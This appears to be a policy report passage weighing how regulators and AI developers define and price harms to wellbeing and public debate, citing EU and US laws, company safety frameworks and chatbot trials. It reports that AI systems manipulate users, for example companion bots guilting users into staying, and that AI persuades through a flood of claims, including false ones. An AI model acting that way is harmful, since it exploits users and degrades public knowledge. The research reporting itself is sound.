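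Two other objections to pricing do not depend on Kant or Raz. The first is that what people will pay to avoid a harm depends on how much money they have. If a rich user would pay $200 to avoid a lonely month and a poor user would pay $20, adding up the amounts counts the rich user's loneliness ten times as heavily, even if both are equally miserable. The second is that nobody can buy a better-informed public alone. A person might refuse to spend $10 on it, since $10 changes nothing, and still vote for a law that makes everyone contribute $10.

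Economists usually reply that refusing to price a harm often means ignoring it. The regulator who counted only a companion chatbot's economic effects, for example, effectively valued some users' loneliness at zero. Economists add that every decision implies a price. If a regulator declines to require a fix that costs $2 per user, it has effectively judged the harm to be worth less than $2 per user. They argue that a written figure would at least give critics something to dispute.

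Without a common unit, a regulator can also be inconsistent. Suppose one safeguard costs $4 million a year and keeps 1,000 users from becoming dependent, while another costs $1 million a year and protects 500. A regulator that requires only the first accepts a cost of $4,000 per user protected but rejects a cost of $2,000. It could find this inconsistency by dividing costs by users, without putting a price on dependence. It needs a price, or an equivalent limit, only to decide when further protection costs too much.

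A prohibition can avoid that decision in extreme cases, but not for small and common harms. Nearly every popular product makes some of its users slightly worse off, so a law against any loss of wellbeing would ban almost all of them. Lawmakers therefore use words such as "serious" and "significant", and somebody has to decide which harms qualify. They may also consider costs at a later stage. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform assesses harm without pricing it, but according to the recitals (Council of the EU, 2022), its remedies should be proportionate to its economic capacity. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it leaves open how much harm justifies how much cost.

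### How European law defines the harm

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires large platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their design, functioning or use, as quoted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Digital Services Act* (2022). The duty applies to those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess these risks at least once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

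The article lists four kinds of risk. Two are the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of information and media pluralism. The other two correspond closely to harms to public epistemics and wellbeing. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* gives their wording. Platforms must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as well as "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". This wording covers any negative effect on civic discourse but only serious harm to wellbeing.

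The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, refer to "societal and economic harm". Under them, platforms should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible. A harm that is small for each person can therefore count if it affects many people. The recitals also mention interface designs that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", and misleading information that is legal.

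These duties apply to an AI assistant only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine, or is part of one. A single feature can qualify a service. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* reports that WhatsApp was added to the list of very large platforms in January 2026 because of Channels, its broadcasting feature, which had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU.

The EU's AI Act instead prohibits some practices. Article 5, as reproduced by the software consultancy INNOQ, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The prohibition applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause "significant harm", or be reasonably likely to, whether to the user, someone else or a group.

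If a companion chatbot tells a man who wants to log off that it will be heartbroken, and he cancels dinner with his sister, that one missed dinner is not significant harm, but a year of them might be. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even if the developer did not intend to manipulate anyone, because the effect on behaviour is sufficient. A developer could still argue that the word "purposefully" in the ban requires intent.

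The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again.

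The code also has a longer list of risks from which developers draw up their own. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), this list covers risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, including harm to democratic processes. A compliance template from the evaluator METR (2025) similarly refers to large-scale harm to "society at large". Dependence or public confusion could qualify, but a developer has to put them on its own list first, whereas it cannot leave out harmful manipulation.

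### The death and dollar thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) prints in full, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

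- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough. The statute's definition is considerably narrower, because a risk has to meet the threshold and also involve one of the three kinds of conduct. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in a day, for example, the deaths alone would not satisfy the definition.

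SB 53 is not an economic test, because 51 deaths meet its threshold without anyone putting a price on a life. It still excludes nearly all the non-market harms that a test limited to economic effects would exclude. Distress, dependence and a less informed public are neither injuries on that scale nor damage to property, and they build up over months rather than in a single incident. The legislature was deliberately targeting disasters, since its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

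New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, grew out of similar concerns. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum considered the proposal's liability standard narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The governor signed the bill after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

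### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. A model would have reached the highest level, "Critical", if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

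OpenAI's reason was that the framework covers only "a specific definition of severe harms", which persuasion did not meet. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this explanation and rejected it. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response but did not think this excused OpenAI, and he cited the old Critical threshold. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. Stevens gave the engineers roughly the same answer, but here a company was deciding what to leave to others.

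The European code then required OpenAI to consider the subject again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with the code and California's law. It repeats the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion as examples of severe harm. It also lists the risk of harmful manipulation, which it describes as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with examples that include election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

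OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on what users do with a model. But OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Without tiers for manipulation, it is hard to see what evidence of manipulation would stop a release.

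The newer document has not replaced the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer document. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the version of the framework that omits persuasion.

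Google DeepMind does have a threshold for manipulation. It appears in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, if the changes are likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google too calls this threshold exploratory.

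Google's threshold leaves out two kinds of harm. It appears under misuse, which the framework defines as harm by "threat actors", so it doesn't cover a product that harms users by working as its developer designed it. It also leaves out manipulation that causes significant but not severe harm. Google has introduced a lower level for harm of that degree, but applies it only to weapons and to models that might undermine human control, not yet to manipulation. According to the framework, Google's other responsibility practices deal with less severe risks.

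Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well a model manipulates people by recording participants' attitudes, randomly assigning them to a model or to a comparison group without AI, and then recording their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. In some groups, the model had an explicit goal of steering the participant. The company measured how effective the manipulation was and how readily the model used it. This shows that a developer can study effects on belief without converting them into money. A change in attitude is not necessarily a harm, though, because good arguments also change people's minds.

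### One slanted answer under seven definitions

In the earlier example, a popular AI assistant gives slightly slanted answers about whether a region's drinking water is safe. Suppose it has 50 million monthly users in the EU, and the slant comes from its training data, so nobody intended it. Nobody falls ill, but residents are about to vote on a new treatment plant, and many of them now slightly misunderstand the problem.

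| Definition | Would it register this harm? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Yes, if the assistant counts as a very large platform or search engine | Any foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse is enough |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | No manipulative technique, and little harm to any one person |
| EU code of practice | Possibly | The developer could list it as a risk to society |
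| California's SB 53 | No | No mass casualties, no major property loss and no single incident |
| New York's RAISE bill of 2025 | No | No mass casualties and no damage near $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Probably not | The slant is accidental, and manipulation has no tiers |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | No | Nobody is misusing the model, and the harm is not severe |

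The result changes somewhat if a bottled-water company has secretly paid for the slant. The AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques becomes relevant, although a challenger would still have to show significant harm. The case also looks more like the campaigns that OpenAI and Google have in mind. SB 53 still does not apply. If the slant leads five million people to spend $20 each on water they don't need, they lose $100 million, which even a regulator limited to economic effects could count. Dropping the economic test therefore does not guarantee that its replacement will cover more harms.

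The companion chatbot case is similar. Article 34 covers serious harm to users' mental wellbeing and its recitals mention addictive design, so the harm would count if the chatbot were large enough and the right kind of service. Article 5 might apply to a chatbot that manipulates people into staying. SB 53's definition would not cover the harm even if dozens of users seriously injured themselves over several months, because their injuries would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed conduct.

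### What the European risk assessments have produced

Article 34 has the widest definition of the seven, so experience with it is the best available evidence on whether direct assessment works. Platforms published their first risk reports in November 2024 and a second set a year later.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many of the first reports concentrated on what users post and neglected how platforms design their services. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram treated physical and mental wellbeing as relevant to several kinds of risk, but did not seriously examine whether Meta's own features might encourage people to use the services in harmful ways. Although the law named the harm, Meta still decided which causes to investigate, and it had a reason not to look very hard because it earns more when people stay longer.

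The European Commission and the national regulators later published their first joint report on these risks. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the report drew on data from the platforms and judged that they generally managed the risks effectively. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report for failing to identify good practices, which the Act requires it to do, and for declining to assess whether platforms were meeting their obligations. It concludes that the report added little to what platforms, researchers and campaign groups had already made public. If so, the report's favourable verdict is weak evidence that users are better off.

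Civic discourse has proved hard to assess because a platform can damage it in opposite ways. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing what an EU report says about systemic risks* notes that the same joint report treats excessive removal of posts as a risk to public debate and free expression. The article regards this as a tactical reply to critics who accuse the EU of censorship. The concern is sensible whatever the motive, but a platform could say it was protecting civic discourse whether it removed a doubtful claim about drinking water or left it up. An assessor needs evidence about what people come to believe, and Article 34 does not specify what that evidence should be.

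Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the interests that platforms must protect as "vaguely-defined and contestable values". *Making systemic risk assessments work* agrees that the Act is vague about the risks, their sources and the remedies, but argues that it can create a "virtuous loop". On this view, early vagueness matters less if each round of assessments improves on the last. The second round gives this view limited support. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD reviewed that round and warned that the system would struggle to govern risks to democracy unless later rounds brought measurable transparency and more rigorous evaluation.

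Regulators now treat wellbeing as a separate topic. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) has a section of about four pages on physical and mental well-being, alongside sections on public health and the protection of minors. It is much harder to tell whether any platform has changed a feature as a result.

The Act also requires platforms to pay for independent audits, and auditors can give a negative opinion. But auditors need a standard for judging whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on civic discourse, and regulators have so far offered little guidance on good practice. The provisions on outside research may prove more useful, because they give approved researchers access to platforms' data. Researchers can then test whether a particular feature makes people lonelier or worse informed without relying on the company's own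 account.

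## Whether harm to users' wellbeing can be measured and priced

If researchers find that a feature makes people lonelier, an assessor who counts only economic effects still has to put a price on the loneliness. In the earlier companion chatbot example, $35 million of loneliness turned a net benefit into a net loss, but the reliability of that figure depends on the method used to estimate it. Economists have several methods, which they have tried mainly on social media. The main chatbot trials, from 2025 and 2026, are too small to detect a slight average loss of wellbeing, though such a loss could amount to billions of pounds across a popular product's users.

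### Three ways to price a loss of wellbeing

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending and regulation, tells officials to start from market prices. It warns that a price can mislead when a product is worse for people's wellbeing than they realise, and describes three alternatives.

Economists using *revealed preference* infer a value from what people do. House prices near parks, for example, show how much buyers will pay for green space. For chatbots, economists could count how many subscribers switch to a more expensive rival that does not plead with them to stay.

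In a *stated preference* survey, people say what they would pay for a benefit, or what they would accept to give it up. The Green Book recommends these surveys only where good evidence from behaviour is lacking, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent. Experimenters can get more careful answers by offering real money, so that a participant who exaggerates misses out on a payment they would have liked.

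*Wellbeing valuation* estimates how an event changes people's satisfaction with their lives, which they usually rate from 0 to 10. They don't have to name a price or say how the event affected them. The Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* values one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices (range £10,000 to £16,000). If a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points in a trial, the gain is worth £2,600 per person per year. An effect that lasts six months is worth half the annual amount.

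The £13,000 still depends on what people say they would pay. According to the Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end of the range is based on the government's existing value for a year of good health, and the upper end on research on willingness to pay for life satisfaction. The health department uses surveys to set the value of a healthy year. Users therefore don't have to price their own loneliness in a wellbeing valuation, but the price used still comes from other people's answers to similar questions.

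An example in the guidance, a study for the water company Anglian Water, shows how far the methods can differ. For sewage flooding inside a home, wellbeing valuation gave about £145,000 per property, while a stated preference survey gave £101,500. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. Customers in the survey were asked about a hypothetical risk, whereas the wellbeing figures came from customers whose homes had flooded. The Treasury does not expect the two methods to match. A regulator could accept a gap of this size if both figures led to the same decision.

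Wellbeing valuation also counts a lost point of wellbeing equally for poor and rich users, which addresses one objection to pricing. Officials who use willingness to pay can correct for income separately. Under the Green Book's formula, a pound lost by a group with half the national median income counts about two and a half times as much as a pound lost by a group at the median.

### Paying to keep something that makes people feel worse

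For social media, the methods may give different answers about whether the product does any good at all. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving social media. Before the 2020 U.S. election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. A random 27 per cent were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay away for just the first week, so everyone deactivated for some time.

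The people who left Facebook for longer reported feeling happier, less depressed and less anxious. Their combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the control group. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small compared with the average psychological intervention in a review the researchers cite, which improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

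Even the Facebook effect could be worth a lot of money. If life satisfaction rose by the same 0.06 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale, the gain would be 0.12 points, worth £1,560 a year or £30 a week. Yet these users wanted up to $25 a week to leave Facebook, which suggests that they valued it even though, judging by their feelings, they were better off without it.

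This calculation is only an illustration, because the experiment did not measure life satisfaction and the Treasury has no standard method for pricing a change in mood. But the disagreement it illustrates could occur, for more than one reason. A man may keep Facebook because his family posts news of a sick nephew there, even though the news upsets him. In that case, his choice is a better guide to what he values than his mood is. But he may also keep it because he has tried to stop using it and can't.

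### Why choices mislead when use is habit-forming

If someone pays $20 for a product, economists usually infer that it is worth at least $20 to them. Rosenquist and colleagues described an addicted user who wants to stop but carries on anyway, and the inference fails for that user. Such an addiction combines poor self-control with habit. Habit alone may be harmless, as it is for someone who practises the piano every day.

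The experiment in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) measured both problems. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

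To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their use, which took effect the next day. The tool was used by 89 per cent of them, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who trusted their future choices would have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts those choices.

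*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The paper also found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. A survey that asked new users what they would pay to avoid becoming dependent would therefore probably produce too low a figure.

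The model also puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is about $80 a year, or $20.3 billion across 254 million American users. An economic test could count this loss without asking users how happy they were. But it might not change the verdict. The 2026 brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. The loss today could also be quite different, because the experiment used an unrepresentative sample and took place during the pandemic, before short videos spread across the platforms.

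Dependence on a companion chatbot could look like a benefit. Suppose a new user would accept $10 to give up the chatbot for a week. A year later he enjoys it less but feels anxious without it, and he wants $40. An economist who relied on these amounts would report that the chatbot had become four times as valuable to him. The economist could reduce the error by asking what limits he would set on his use for next month, or by asking how much he would accept once he had spent some weeks without the chatbot.

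### Products that users wish did not exist

Choices can also mislead when people use a product because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial reason to answer truthfully. The standard measure of a platform's value assumes that other people keep using it. But a student who leaves while her friends stay may miss out on their social life, so the payment she asks for to leave includes compensation for a harm the platform itself causes.

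A student might want $50 to leave Instagram for a month on her own, but pay $10 for the whole campus to leave together. The standard measure would record a benefit of $50, although she would be $10 better off if nobody had Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues found a benefit to students on the standard measure, but a loss once they counted the effects on non-users. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

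The experiments show that an economic measure can count an externality if researchers ask the right question. They also cast doubt on estimates of social media's value that assume people leave one at a time. It is less clear how far the finding applies to chatbots. Lacking a companion chatbot doesn't exclude anyone from social events, but a student might well feel forced to use an AI assistant because her classmates do, and might prefer a ban that covered all of them. To find out, researchers would have to ask what she would pay for everyone to stop, as well as what she would accept to stop alone.

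### What the chatbot trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

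The trial's best-known result is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but a bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot. The randomised comparisons showed smaller and less consistent effects. At a given level of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people with a text one, though this advantage faded among heavier users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but also less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

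Loneliness fell slightly overall in Fang and colleagues' trial. Because every group used a chatbot, they warned that holidays or the season could explain the fall. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) supports this warning. In that trial of a chatbot built to support students' wellbeing, loneliness fell over the semester even among students without the chatbot, though it fell faster among those who had it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addressed the problem by comparing people who chatted with the companion app Replika for three weeks with others who played word games.

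The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours every night.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested one design choice, how warmly a model behaves towards users. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. In one group, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

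At first, people rated the friendlier versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that makes users' choices poor evidence of benefit.

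The trial did not show that friendlier versions damaged users' wellbeing. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the friendlier and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics, but did no worse than people who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggested that the people who discussed emotional subjects had missed a benefit, not suffered a harm, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the one-conversation group.

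Most people use AI assistants for work and information rather than company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 regular ChatGPT users, 84 per cent of whom used it mostly for productivity. Half stopped using AI for two weeks and half for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day control group.

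This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary assistant can make people lonelier while doing what its developer intended, but it has several weaknesses. About 26 per cent of the control group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Participants could earn $80 for stopping for two weeks, while the control group could earn less than $6, which may have affected how they felt. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, and a trial of that size that finds a smaller effect has often overestimated it by chance. They found no significant change in emotional state or general wellbeing, so the loneliness has no obvious price under the Treasury's method.

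Only weaker evidence exists for longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that companionship use predicted lower wellbeing. The study was not randomised, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. People may also turn to a companion because their friendships are failing. In the Facebook and Instagram study, Allcott and colleagues compared their experimental results with those from standard non-experimental methods and found that the non-experimental results were wrong in unpredictable directions. A court or regulator should therefore be wary of basing a price on the Character.AI study.

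### A loss of 0.02 points

Suppose a chatbot feature lowers its users' life satisfaction by an average of 0.02 points for a year, a figure invented for illustration. With 10 million users, the total loss is 200,000 point-years. At £13,000 per point-year, that comes to £2.6 billion, or £260 per user. If a subscription costs £15 a month, the average harm exceeds the £180 a user pays over the year.

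A trial would struggle to detect it. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2, dividing that by 0.02 gives 100, and the trial needs about 157,000 people per group. Because the ratio is squared, a trial needs far fewer people to detect a larger effect.

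| Average loss (points) | Value per user per year | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | £260 | 157,000 |
| 0.1 | £1,300 | 6,300 |
| 0.2 | £2,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.6 | £7,800 | 175 |

Zhao and colleagues' target of 0.3 standard deviations corresponds to the bottom row. If emotional health moves in step with life satisfaction, the confidence interval Kirk and colleagues reported for emotional health corresponds to about 0.1 points of life satisfaction either way. A finding of "no discernible effect" is therefore compatible with a loss or gain of £1,300 per person per year.

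Researchers can use a smaller trial if they adjust for each person's earlier answers. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, about 80,000 people per group would be enough. University researchers could hardly pay that many people to give up a chatbot. A developer could switch the feature off for a random group of users at little cost, since even 314,000 people are only about 3 per cent of 10 million users. But if one user in ten answered the survey, the developer would have to invite more than 3 million.

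Making a trial larger does not remove bias. Suppose the feature makes no difference, but one user in a hundred in the group without it does not answer the survey, and those users are 2 points less satisfied than the rest. The average among the remaining users rises by 0.02 points, so the feature appears to do the same harm as in the example. In its guidance, the Treasury expresses "almost no confidence" in very small trials of trivial changes with noisy measures, and advises against wellbeing valuation when a change is too slight to register in people's answers. An assessor therefore should not multiply a guess of 0.02 by £13,000 and present the result as evidence.

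The side that bears the burden of proof will usually lose, so a feature suspected of lowering users' wellbeing by 0.02 points would stay if a challenger had to prove the loss and be removed if the developer had to rule it out. How an assessment rule assigns that burden may therefore matter more than the price it puts on a point of wellbeing.

The average effect may also be the wrong thing to look for. The Treasury assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, so it values a loss of 0.02 points each for 10 million users and a loss of 2 points each for 100,000 users both at £2.6 billion. Many people would consider the concentrated loss much worse. It is also far easier to detect if researchers know whom to study, because a trial among those 100,000 users would need only about 16 people per group. Overuse of social media varies widely between people, which suggests that researchers should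 look for the users who are harmed most, for instance among people who have repeatedly tried to stop.

### Results that would settle the dispute

Several trials have now measured loneliness and life satisfaction, so Ginsburg's doubt about measuring compassion seems too strong to apply to them. The dispute is more about whether anyone can attribute a change in them to a particular product and agree on what that change is worth.

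A trial of a single chatbot feature, lasting at least six months and including heavy users, would do most to settle whether the feature harms wellbeing. It should measure life satisfaction as well as loneliness, and the groups should answer the surveys at the same rate. If independent researchers repeated the trial on other chatbots and found a similar loss of wellbeing, a regulator limited to economic effects could count it. If the trials could rule out even a small loss, critics would have to drop the claim or show that the harm falls on a particular group. A judge in an antitrust case would still need evidence that reduced competition had caused the loss.

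Trials should sometimes cover whole schools or workplaces, because trials of scattered individuals cannot show what happens when everyone stops using AI together. When one person gives up AI, colleagues may still ask a chatbot for help instead of asking that person. If everyone stops, they may talk to each other more, or they may all fall behind on their work.

The assessor may not need an exact price. The Green Book recommends calculating a "switching value", the point at which a decision would change. Suppose a chatbot has a net benefit of £30 million a year before counting loneliness. At £13,000 per point-year, that equals about 2,300 point-years. If 10,000 users become lonelier, an average loss of 0.23 points would cancel the benefit. A university team could run a trial large enough to detect a loss of that size, with about 1,200 of these users in each group.

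Assessors could agree on a price only if the methods based on choice and on life satisfaction gave similar results. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to keep using a chatbot, take them off it for two months, tell them how their life satisfaction had changed, and then ask again. If most of those who had felt better no longer wanted the chatbot, the two methods would agree, and the earlier willingness to pay would look like a product of habit. If they understood the result and would still pay as much as before, further trials could not settle the price, and the assessor would have to decide whether to protect people's satisfaction or respect their choices.

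## Whether harm to public knowledge and debate can be shown as an economic effect

Harm to public knowledge and debate is harder to fit into an economic test than a harm like loneliness. A trial can compare how lonely people are with and without a chatbot, and an assessor can then argue about the monetary value of the difference. When public knowledge suffers, much of the loss falls on people who never used the product, and nobody buys or sells a society's shared knowledge. A user may also be delighted with an answer that leaves the public worse informed.

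### What one voter would pay for a correct answer

Suppose a town of 100,000 people is voting on two designs for a water treatment plant, and the better design would save each resident $100, or $10 million in total. An AI assistant's slanted answer turns one voter against the better design. If a single vote has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the result, her mistake costs the town $1,000 on average, but her own share is only one cent. She therefore has almost no financial reason to pay for a more accurate assistant, and an economist who valued accuracy at what she would pay for it would find hardly any rise in the assistant's quality-adjusted price.

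The $1,000 is still an economic loss. A regulator that counts losses to everyone could include it, if it knew which design was better and how many votes the assistant had changed. A court following *Professional Engineers* could not include it, because the town has not lost any competition. Other losses never affect a decision that has a price. For example, residents who stop believing the water company even when it tells the truth may be worse off for years without anyone being charged for it.

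Public knowledge is also harder to measure than loneliness. People who use the assistant talk to neighbours who don't, so a trial comparing the two groups would miss any mistake that had spread to both. On a disputed subject, an assessor also has to decide which answer is right before counting mistakes. Many researchers have studied persuasion instead, because they can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion without deciding which opinion is right.

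### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

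Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
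|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

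Accuracy mattered less to persuasion than the number of claims made. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Thirteen averages are a small sample, but participants' ratings support the finding. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that the partner had made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

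In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Persuasion can therefore have an effect that is measurable in money, although a gift to charity is not a harm. If an AI talked people into a bad investment, a regulator could measure their losses in the same way.

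Most of the change in opinion did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 re-rated the proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month.

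### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

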